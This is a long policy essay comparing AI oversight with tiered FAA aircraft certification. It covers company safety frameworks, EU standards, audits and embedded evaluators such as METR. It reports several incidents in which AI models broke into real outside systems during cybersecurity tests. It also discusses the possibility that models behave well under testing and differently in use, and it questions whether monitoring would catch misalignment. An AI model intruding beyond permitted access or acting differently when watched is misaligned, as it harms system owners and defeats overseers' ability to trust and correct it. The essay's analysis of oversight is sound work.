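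Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause training or release if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped this as a unilateral commitment. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. Critics replied that the promise to stop had given the levels their force.

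Both arguments have merit, and they show a weakness in any tier that a company sets for itself. An AI company that keeps an expensive promise has no assurance that anyone will hold its rivals to the same one. A light-sport manufacturer, by contrast, cannot use a competitor's violation of a standard as a reason to exempt itself, because the FAA can refuse certificates to both.

Under the revised policy, Anthropic publishes regular risk reports. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August 2026 report covers each type of risk by threat and by model, and separates the company's own measures from recommendations for the whole industry. This gives readers more detail than a single level would, but makes it harder to predict which finding would stop a release.

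Companies have also begun to discuss a shared measure. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would agree not to pass each limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Loss describes the trained model rather than the resources used to train it, so it captures efficiency gains that a compute threshold misses. But as Kaplan notes, pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

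### Access for vetted users

The nearest AI counterpart to a pilot licence is a programme that gives approved users a stronger or less restricted model. In 2025 OpenAI announced one for life scientists, who could apply for a version of GPT-5 with fewer restrictions on biology. In February 2026 it started Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets security professionals who verify their identity use its models for defensive work that the ordinary safeguards might block. Anthropic went further in April 2026 when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to selected companies and software maintainers to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers had similar tools.

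A request to find the flaw in a piece of software looks the same whether it comes from the software's maintainer or a thief, so a limit on the model cannot solve the problem these programmes address. A company cannot refuse all such requests without hampering defenders, or grant them all without also helping attackers. Sorting users lets the company treat defenders and attackers differently, much as the FAA sets separate limits for pilots and aircraft.

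The comparison with pilots has limits. An examiner tests whether a pilot has the skill to avoid an accident, whereas an AI company checks who its customers are and what they intend to do. A test of competence would be of little help because the main danger is a skilled user with bad intentions. Identity checks can also be defeated by stealing an approved account, a problem that flight tests do not have. The company that grants access usually earns money from it, while the FAA gains nothing by licensing another pilot.

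None of the three state laws defines classes of user or sets conditions for admitting them, though a transparency report must mention restrictions that generally apply to a model's use. Limiting access does not exempt a company from publishing the report. Under SB 53, a company "deploys" a frontier model when it makes the model available to any third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

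The most restricted models are those that only a company's own staff can use. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August report described an unreleased system, "Model 2", that scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. A developer does not have to publish a transparency report for a frontier model that it uses only internally. A large enough developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but the public has no right to see that summary.

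## Standards and outside checks for AI

Tiers settle which AI companies have to demonstrate safety, but someone still has to decide what counts as a demonstration and check it. For light-sport aircraft, an industry committee decides what counts, and the manufacturer does most of the checking. For AI, the European Union has one finished standard with legal weight under its AI Act, and it covers a company's procedures, not the behaviour of its AI. The United States relies mainly on voluntary standards and on outside evaluators who work inside leading companies, on terms those companies agreed to. Aviation regulators face the same questions because manufacturers want to put machine learning into aircraft.

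### How a European standard gains legal weight

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are largely performance-based. For example, a provider must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act gives no figure and no test. The European Commission asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to fill in the detail. Their members are the national standards organisations of European countries, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, does the drafting. A standard normally goes through four stages:

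1. JTC 21 writes a draft and invites comments and votes from national members. This stage is the enquiry.
2. The national members hold a formal vote on the final text, and CEN and CENELEC publish it.
3. The Commission checks whether the standard accurately reflects the Act, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.
4. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard.

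From then on, the authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. They can still act if they find evidence that the provider doesn't meet them. As under part 23, the provider may use a different method but must justify it.

For some biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, the choice also affects who checks them. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a provider may assess its own system only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise, an outside body must assess it. Once the committee finishes its standards, providers that fully apply them can therefore avoid the outside check.

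### One finished standard and many drafts

The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, tells providers how to run a quality management system. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on July 12, 2026, and it gained legal effect on October 14, according to the regulatory tracker Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) promotes it with the words "This standard changes everything". Its legal effect is much narrower, because it supports only Article 17 of the Act, which concerns quality management. A company could keep perfect records and control every revision of its hiring software, and the software could still reject qualified applicants. The standards that deal more directly with the system itself are unfinished:

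| Standard | Subject | Latest recorded status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published; harmonised since October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft, sent out for enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft, in enquiry since May 2026; publication planned for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft, in enquiry since May 2026; publication planned for May 2027 |

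Luxembourg's Portail Qualité counts 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development. The published count overstates progress because it includes technical reports on sustainable AI and data quality, and a standard on the competence of AI ethicists, none of which gives a provider a presumption of conformity.

The committee is well behind schedule. The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025. According to the catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, the cybersecurity draft reached the enquiry stage more than eight months after its due date. The entry for *prEN 18229-1* shows a delay of more than 15 months for the logging draft.

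These delays affected the law itself. Most high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, when providers would have had almost no standards to follow. In November 2025, the Commission proposed to start the duties only after it had confirmed that standards and other support were available, with a final deadline in case they never were. A slow committee could therefore have delayed the duties until that deadline. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the amendment the EU's Council approved in June 2026 set fixed dates instead.

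The new dates leave little time for delays. EN 18286 took legal effect about three months after it was adopted. If the logging standard appears as planned on May 30, 2027 and takes equally long, providers of hiring or credit-scoring systems will have about three months to apply it before their duties begin in December 2027. Another 15-month delay would push the standard well past that date.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC have decided to let a draft standard skip the formal vote if it gets a positive result in the enquiry (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). JTC 21 then deals with the comments in the next version. Companies get a standard sooner, but the first version they use can still contain a flaw that someone pointed out during the enquiry. The two bodies describe the measure as exceptional and temporary.

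Outsiders also have trouble following how AI standards are developed. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

None of these standards is specific to frontier models. For general-purpose models, the EU uses a code of practice that independent experts wrote in 2025 with comments from companies, academics and civil society. A developer can sign the code and use it to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Under the code's safety chapter, developers of the most capable models set and justify their own risk tiers, so the chapter adds structure to company frameworks without replacing them.

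### What a management certificate leaves untested

A company outside Europe can already get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard requires the company to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An accredited auditor then examines documents, interviews staff and checks whether the company follows its own procedures.

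The standard sets no maximum error rate and no limit on dangerous abilities. An auditor does not have to test whether a model can be made to help with a bioweapon or measure how often it ignores instructions. The company also chooses the scope, so a certificate may cover one product and leave out others.

Anthropic obtained this certificate in January 2025. A year later, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorized access to an outside company's systems during a cybersecurity test. The certificate never covered how a future model would behave, so the incident does not mean that the auditor made a mistake, but it does show why a customer should not treat the certificate as equivalent to a type certificate.

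The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes an even looser approach. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework divides the work of managing AI risk into govern, map, measure and manage functions. A 2024 supplement lists risks particular to generative AI and suggests responses. Both are voluntary, and neither sets a threshold for passing. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests models from companies that agree to take part.

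California's SB 53 gives AI standards some indirect force by requiring large frontier developers to explain how their safety frameworks incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices. The developers still decide which ones matter and how far to follow them.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. ("Super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

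- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it breaks into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator who also assesses them;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the findings and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

This design would give AI companies an outside check on their controls. Light-sport manufacturers get one only when the FAA audits them. But the accord created no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

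The signatories later agreed on dates. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

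The order of the deadlines is a problem because a company must hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for the auditor to check. Each company also sets its own standards, so two companies could pass their audits while meeting very different requirements. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could eventually narrow the difference.

The accord also does not define who may serve as an auditor. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that without rules on qualifications and conflicts of interest, a company could hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review, or agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai has a commercial interest in such rules, since Schellman sells accredited AI audits and issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The argument still holds up, because the FAA had to stop light-sport aviation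 companies from signing declarations for aircraft they had neither designed nor built, and a vague rule on auditors invites the same trouble.

Some auditors have begun to add technical tests to their reviews of procedures. Desai describes a joint scheme from the accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC that combines an established audit of security controls with quarterly tests of AI agents. Repeat testing suits AI agents because they change much faster than airplanes do.

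### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is the closest thing an AI company has to an FAA inspector. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. Six of them received workspace and company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Its definition of independence includes the financial condition that an evaluator should not own shares in the company it assesses.

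OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI said each would work within an agreed scope and publish independently.

The terms on which evaluators publish have varied:

| Work | What the evaluators could see | What the company could hold back |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of misalignment risk at Anthropic, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anything, including the whole review; Anthropic removed nothing |
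| METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | The internal report and extensive unpublished data | Any non-public information; Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Much of what an employee can see | Certain sensitive findings, but not the report as a whole |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Material within the agreed scope | Confidential information; OpenAI can also ask for a delay |

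With greater access, METR learned more but the public did not. The October review appeared in full, although Anthropic could have blocked it. The November assessment drew on much more evidence, but Anthropic redacted much more from it, because the data that reveals the most about a company is often the most valuable to its rivals. METR could at least tell readers that Anthropic had removed material and whether a conclusion depended on it. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic gave up the right to veto the embedded team's reports.

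#### What METR concluded

The October review examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this argument on eight claims, including that the models probably cannot do much in secret, that any misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, that severe and pervasive misalignment has probably not gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop most of the rest. The report also includes a review by Claude, which can catch errors in the reasoning but is not an independent check on whether Claude is trustworthy.

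Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

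The reason for the agreement therefore matters more than the agreement itself. Capabilities grow with each model, so a conclusion that depends on their limits soon becomes outdated. An airplane wing's strength does not change when the manufacturer designs another wing, but METR's October conclusion provides little evidence about Anthropic's next model. The review was also light, because its three contributors worked only from the risk report.

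METR also reached a mixed verdict on whether AI might speed up AI research dangerously. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

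#### How much an invited evaluator can do

Preparing evidence for an outside organization has already led Anthropic to find an incident it had missed. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but that search had overlooked some tests with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and then found a fourth incident. Anthropic next scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no further case as serious.

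Critics doubt that this amounts to real oversight. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants, and METR's people are too close to the companies they assess. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

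A month after Gyges wrote, Anthropic announced that it could not veto the embedded team's reports, which answers part of the criticism. METR's unfavourable findings also count against the idea that it simply approves what it sees. The complaint about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compared the arrangement to resident bank examiners, but a bank examiner's agency can impose penalties, and the FAA can refuse a certificate. METR can only publish a finding and hope that the company, its customers or a government will act on it.

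From 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to have a yearly outside audit, so they will no longer be able to end all outside review when it becomes inconvenient. But the auditor will probably spend much of the time checking whether the company kept the promises in its own safety framework, so a company that made strict promises could fail even if one that made lax promises would pass.

### Machine learning in aircraft

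Aviation regulators have a strict method for approving software, but it fits machine learning badly. Under the usual standard, DO-178C, engineers must link the code to written requirements and test it. For critical software, they must also show that the tests exercised all of the code, and for the most critical software, they must examine each condition within each decision.

This method does not work for a neural network because the code that runs it is short and repetitive, mostly multiplying and adding numbers. A single camera image may execute nearly every line, but that is almost no evidence of whether the network can recognise a white glider against a cloud. That ability depends on numbers the network learned from its training data, and no engineer wrote a requirement for each of them.

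Testing alone can fill the gap only where a failure would do little harm. Suppose a component fails at a constant average rate of λ per flight hour. The chance of seeing no failures in n hours is e^(−λn). To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below λ, engineers need enough failure-free hours to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

n = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

FAA guidance on aircraft systems allows a lower failure rate when the consequences are worse. It also allows higher rates in the smallest single-engine piston airplanes than in airliners, in line with the safety continuum:

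| Worst effect of a failure | Allowed rate per hour, small piston airplane | Failure-free test hours needed | Allowed rate per hour, airliner | Failure-free test hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 10⁻³ | 3,000 |
| Major: much smaller safety margins | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
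| Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft or many deaths | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion |

A manufacturer could fly 3,000 test hours in a year or two, but three billion hours would take a single aircraft more than 340,000 years. Simulation helps only as far as it resembles real flight, and retraining the network would weaken the evidence from earlier tests. Regulators and manufacturers have therefore started with components whose failure a pilot would notice and could easily correct.

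#### The FAA's distinction between learned and learning AI

The FAA set out its approach in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. Two of its principles come from the system for small aircraft. One is to use the safety continuum, so that experience with low-risk uses comes first, and the other is to rely on industry consensus standards. A third principle is to avoid treating AI as a person, so responsibility stays with the people who design and operate the system, as it does for any other equipment.

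The roadmap also distinguishes "learned" from "learning" AI. A learned system finishes training before it enters service and then stays fixed, so the FAA can evaluate a particular version, and the manufacturer can submit the next version as a design change. A learning system keeps changing in use, so an aircraft may behave differently after it is approved, and two aircraft of the same model may come to behave differently from each other. One approval would not be enough for such a system, and the FAA would need some form of continuing assurance. The roadmap addresses learned systems first and leaves learning systems for later work.

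#### Europe's levels and the missing standard

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts aviation AI by how much of the work people hand over to it:

| Level | Role of the AI | Role of the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Improves the information a person receives | Decides and acts |
| 1B | Helps a person choose what to do | Decides and acts |
| 2A | Carries out assigned tasks | Directs and monitors the AI |
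| 2B | Works with a person towards a shared goal | Shares the work and can take over |
| 3A | Decides and acts | Can override the AI |
| 3B | Decides and acts | Cannot override the AI |

EASA published guidance for level 1 in 2021 and extended it to level 2 in March 2024. The guidance replaces part of the ordinary software process with "learning assurance". The applicant first defines the conditions in which the system will work, such as light, weather and range of distances. It must then show that the training data represent those conditions, keep separate data for testing, measure how well the model handles examples it has not seen, and verify the model again after installing it on the aircraft's computer. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for trustworthy AI in aviation.

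Both agencies want an industry standard to supply the detail. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aerospace standards, is working on one, called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. The standard concentrates on models that stay fixed after training, so it matches the FAA's learned category. The committee had identified the main gaps in existing standards by 2021, but the new standard was still a draft in 2025. Until the agencies accept a finished text, each applicant has to propose its own method and persuade the regulator that it works.

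PilotEye is one of the first products to test this route. The American avionics company Avidyne and the Swiss company Daedalean designed it to spot other aircraft with cameras and a neural network, and to show them to the pilot. It only advises the pilot, which puts it at EASA's lowest level. If it misses an aircraft, a pilot who is still looking out of the window is in roughly the same position as one flying without it. The companies sought a supplemental type certificate from the FAA, with EASA reviewing the system in parallel. They first hoped to finish by about 2024, but had announced no approval by mid-2025. Establishing acceptable evidence had already taken years, even for a neural network with one narrow task and a human pilot as backup.

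## Whether the conditions that made aviation tiers workable hold for AI

Several proposals would have the US government approve frontier models much as the FAA approves aircraft designs. The most detailed, *Certified Safe* (2024), adapts type certification for a hypothetical "Federal AI Administration". A model would go through these steps:

1. The developer reports how much compute it plans to use. The process covers models above 10²⁶ operations, and the regulator can add smaller ones with unusual features.
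2. Before training, the developer applies for permission. It describes the model, predicts what the model will be able to do at set points in training, and shows that its data centres are secure.
3. During training, the regulator lists the requirements the model has to meet, and the developer plans experiments for each.
4. After training, the developer runs the experiments. The regulator gets full access to the model and repeats a sample of them, preferably without saying in advance which ones.
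5. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator states how the developer may deploy it. The developer must then keep testing it and report incidents.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, makes a similar proposal in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wants outside experts to test the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses FAA certification as a pattern for separate gates before training, before publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and before selling access to it.

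In all of these, the government decides before release, as it does for a type certificate. None of them builds on the light-sport system, in which the manufacturer determines whether its aircraft meets the standards.

*We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (Stoica, 2026) objects to relying on approval before release. People can give a general-purpose system any task and any tool, so no test can cover everything it might do. Stoica would keep testing as a baseline but put most of the effort into monitoring systems in use. He also wants duties to grow with a system's impact, autonomy and exposure, which is close to the FAA's safety continuum. He chairs Arena, a company that evaluates AI models, so he has a commercial interest in continuous evaluation.

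### When rules that set a goal work

Performance-based rules have a mixed record outside aviation. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) found that the case for them rests mostly on theory, and that they can work badly when regulators cannot define, measure or monitor performance well enough.

New Zealand's building code is the best-known failure of performance-based regulation. Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* reports that a code that took effect on January 1, 1993 replaced detailed construction standards with performance goals to encourage innovation. Many buildings built under it leaked and rotted. Easton's *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience* reports repair estimates from NZ$11.3 billion, or 6 percent of annual GDP, to NZ$33 billion. The higher figure assumes repairs to 110,000 homes at an average of NZ$300,000 each.

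Defenders of the code blame the way people applied it. A writer in the trade magazine Building Today argues that not one leaky building complied with it. If so, the goal was sound, but nobody made sure that builders met it. Regulatory Toolkit's *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* describes local authorities that ran the system separately, with weak feedback about results, and an insurance and legal system that failed to price the main causes of leaks. *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* explains that New Zealand adopted a more cautious regime in 2004 that still set goals.

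Rules that set goals need results that appear soon enough to correct, and someone who is still responsible for them. Construction can lack both, since a leaking wall can take years to rot, and by then the builder may have gone out of business. Light-sport aircraft manufacturers partly meet the second condition because their duties continue after the sale. AI systems vary much more in how well they meet these conditions.

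### A risk measure that is hard to game

An airplane's stall speed is the same whether or not an inspector is watching, but other machines can be built to pass a test and behave differently afterwards. Volkswagen, for example, sold diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote the software that made its diesel cars pollute less in emissions tests than on the road. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) raises the possibility that training itself teaches an advanced model to behave well in tests and differently in use. It also warns that test questions may have leaked into the training data.

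Tests of dangerous abilities show that a model has an ability more reliably than they show that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a test network has that ability, but one that fails may either lack it or have been given poor tools or instructions. Such tests therefore give good grounds for putting a model in a strict tier but weaker grounds for leaving it in a lenient one. *Certified Safe* proposes to narrow this gap by requiring testers to draw out a model's worst behaviour and letting the regulator keep some experiments secret.

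No test of an AI system yet produces a risk figure like those used in aviation. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) contrasts AI rules, which set no numerical limit on failures, with aviation rules, which limit failures per flight hour. The FAA's rule for commercial space launches also sets a number, capping expected casualties at 0.0001. *Certified Safe* concedes that nobody can reasonably expect such precision for frontier models, because regulators have little experience of the harms and the models change quickly.

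### Harm limited by seats and speed

Seat and speed limits reduce the harm one light-sport accident can do. A crash may kill the four people aboard and perhaps some on the ground, but it does not make another airplane more likely to crash. One AI model may serve millions of people at once, and every copy has the same flaws. Someone who finds a way around the model's safeguards can keep using that method until the developer blocks it.

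Operators can deny an AI agent internet access, cap its spending or have a person approve each payment. These limits resemble those the FAA puts on amateur-built aircraft instead of scrutinizing their design. They work as long as the agent cannot get around them, which is a safe assumption for a program that sorts invoices but not for one that can break into computer networks.

### A known amount of use

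Accident rates for light-sport aircraft are uncertain partly because researchers have to estimate flight hours. Crash rates for driverless cars are more certain because the operator knows how far each car has travelled. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

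The analysis is Waymo's own, and even this distance is too short to compare fatal crashes. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so they would have had only about three over the same distance. But a regulator can use such data, and can also limit where the cars go. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure, while the cars kept running on city streets.

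Fatal crashes of small aircraft are hard to miss, though the number of hours flown is uncertain. A chatbot company can count its conversations exactly, but it often can't tell which ones led to harm. If someone follows bad medical advice and falls ill a week later, the company may never find out.

### A product that stays as certified

A light-sport airplane stays as its manufacturer built it unless someone alters it, and a major alteration needs authorization. A developer can also freeze an AI model. Under the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, every new version would need to be assessed, which would limit how often a manufacturer could update the model.

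General-purpose models are harder to keep unchanged. Carpenter and Ezell point out that other companies can retrain a model or build software around it that changes what it can do, and the regulator may never see the modified version. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can make such changes. Even an unmodified model can become more dangerous when someone connects it to a new tool.

One advantage of software is that tests are much cheaper to repeat. *Certified Safe* would require developers to repeat a large sample of their tests if they change a model before release, and notes that automated tests may cost little to rerun. But a trial that measures how much a model helps human novices would take as long the second time as the first.

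*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of particular models, so nobody would have to decide when a modified model counts as new. The FAA also checks companies when it grants production certificates, but it approves the design as well. A check on the company alone could miss a dangerous model from a well-run developer.

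### An independent accident investigator

The NTSB could press the FAA to ground the Zodiac partly because the board had not written the rules that let the airplane fly. The three state AI laws require developers to report serious incidents but create no separate body to investigate them. METR examined the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, but as a nonprofit it cannot compel a company to hand over evidence.

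*Beyond Training* (2026) endorses two aviation practices for the EU's incident reports, using independent investigators and separating reporting from liability. A team led from MIT has proposed similar measures for AI in health care, including an auditing body modelled on the NTSB and limited immunity for people who report unsafe tools, according to Ouyang's *Stratospheric safety standards*. Pilots already get such protection for unintentional mistakes. Extending it to companies carries more risk, because a company might report an incident to escape the consequences of cutting corners.

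AI incidents can be easier to reconstruct than airplane crashes, because an AI company can store every step an agent took, while many small airplanes carry no flight recorder. Anthropic found incidents of its own by searching such records. But the records belong to the company, so an investigator would need a legal right to see them.

### Tests kept away from the public

Test pilots start with the conditions where they trust the design most, then move toward its limits in small steps. O'Connor, a former Air Force flight test engineer, recommends the same approach for AI.

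The method assumes that a failed test harms few people outside the test. That assumption failed in 2026, when models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google reached real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In Anthropic's cases, the instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet.

A test of whether an AI model can break into networks also tests the barrier around the model. Companies can correct a misconfiguration, but the barrier is still more likely to fail as models get better at breaking in. Test flights have killed people too, but a better wing does not make the airfield's safeguards more likely to fail. For these models, approval at release comes too late to prevent the first harm. *Certified Safe* requires permission before training, which fits the danger better, provided that the regulator also inspects the test environment.

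### A regulator able to judge the evidence

Even the FAA has trouble with new technology. The agency admits in its roadmap that it cannot rely on its conventional aviation experience to oversee AI, and reports hiring a chief adviser and several certification specialists for AI. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2023 that the FAA had struggled with how to certify new kinds of aircraft, such as electric air taxis, according to Aerospace America.

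The United States would have to build most of this capacity for AI. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* suggests that it could come from either the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation or private verification organizations, which appear in two draft bills in Congress. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's proposal for federal rules for giving far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how to measure risk, set thresholds or assess models.

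Carpenter and Ezell give an idea of the gap in oversight by noting that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. They also use drug regulation to warn about promises to test later. Five years after the Food and Drug Administration approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had committed to.

### Nine years against eight months

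In 2008 the FAA began the study that led to the part 23 rewrite, and the new rules took effect in 2017. AI abilities can change greatly in far less time. In April 2026 a model beat the UK AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network for the first time. By December 1, two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network in every completed run, as the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, used no active defenders and accidentally given the models extra access at the start, but the network was hardened and had no deliberate weakness. A run with the stronger model typically cost $168.

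The nine-year rewrite of part 23 lasted as long as thirteen such eight-month periods. But performance-based rules let regulators replace a test without the slower work of rewriting the regulation. Congress could require developers to keep the risk of cyberattacks below some level and let an agency choose the tests. The FAA similarly accepts new editions of industry standards without changing part 23.

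The FAA's lists of accepted standards for part 23 came out in 2018, 2022, 2025 and 2026. Even if the revisions had been yearly, the whole change from the institute's easiest network to its hardest could have happened between two of them. An AI regulator would need to have harder tests ready and the power to adopt them within weeks. That would leave little time for public comment, so the people who choose the tests would have more power and less outside scrutiny than an ASTM committee.

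### The Boeing 737 MAX and delegated approval

Critics of letting companies certify their own work can point to the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a faulty sensor led an automatic system to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the system.

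Supporters of the light-sport model can reply that this happened in the airliner tier, where the FAA approves the design. Congress aimed its reforms at that tier too. According to the FAA's *Notice 8110.119*, the reform act requires applicants for part 25 type certificates to disclose safety-critical information. The act also has the FAA check at several milestones whether changes have made a system novel or unusual.

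This is a fair defence of the rules for small aircraft, but it doesn't help much with frontier AI. Relying on the developer's word is acceptable for light-sport aircraft because the stakes are low. A frontier model could do as much harm as an airliner crash or more, so a regulator that relied on the developer's word there would repeat the arrangement that failed at Boeing.

*Certified Safe* suggests that AI companies have a stronger reason to be honest than Boeing, which rarely needs a new design approved. AI companies need approval for new models every year or two, so a damaged reputation would quickly hurt them. But competition discourages honesty. Boeing was hurrying to match a new Airbus, and AI companies are under similar pressure with every release.

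The 737 MAX also shows that a good compliance record is limited evidence of safety. *Bounding the Black Box* reports that no commercial crash has ever been attributed to a failure in software certified under the DO-178 standard. The 737 MAX crashes fit that record because the software met Boeing's requirements, but those requirements were wrong because they let a single sensor trigger the system. *Certified Safe* describes writing a complete list of requirements as perhaps the most serious obstacle to approving AI models.

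### Three systems in a tiered scheme

The table applies the main duties from aviation to three hypothetical AI systems.

| Duty | Classifier that flags eye disease in photographs | Assistant that answers the public's questions | Frontier agent that writes and runs code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed declaration that the system meets a standard | Works if someone outside checks the test data | Works for specific claims, such as how often it refuses dangerous requests | Too weak alone |
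| Limits on use | Approved cameras and patient groups | Hard to draw, because people ask about anything | Work only if the agent cannot bypass them |
| Qualified or vetted users | Trained clinic staff | Impractical for most uses | Useful against misuse by customers |
| New tests after a change | Repeat the original test | Automated tests, then gradual release | Tests during training as well as before release |
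| Incident investigation | Compare missed cases with later diagnoses | Needs a way to find harms outside the chat | Needs access to the company's internal records |

#### The classifier

The eye-disease classifier fits the scheme best. Suppose the standard requires it to detect at least 90 percent of cases. The manufacturer tests it on photographs of 500 diseased eyes, and the classifier detects 470, or 94 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 92 to 96 percent, so the classifier passes. An outside laboratory can repeat the test in a few days with photographs the manufacturer has never seen. If a clinic buys a different camera, the manufacturer repeats the test with it.

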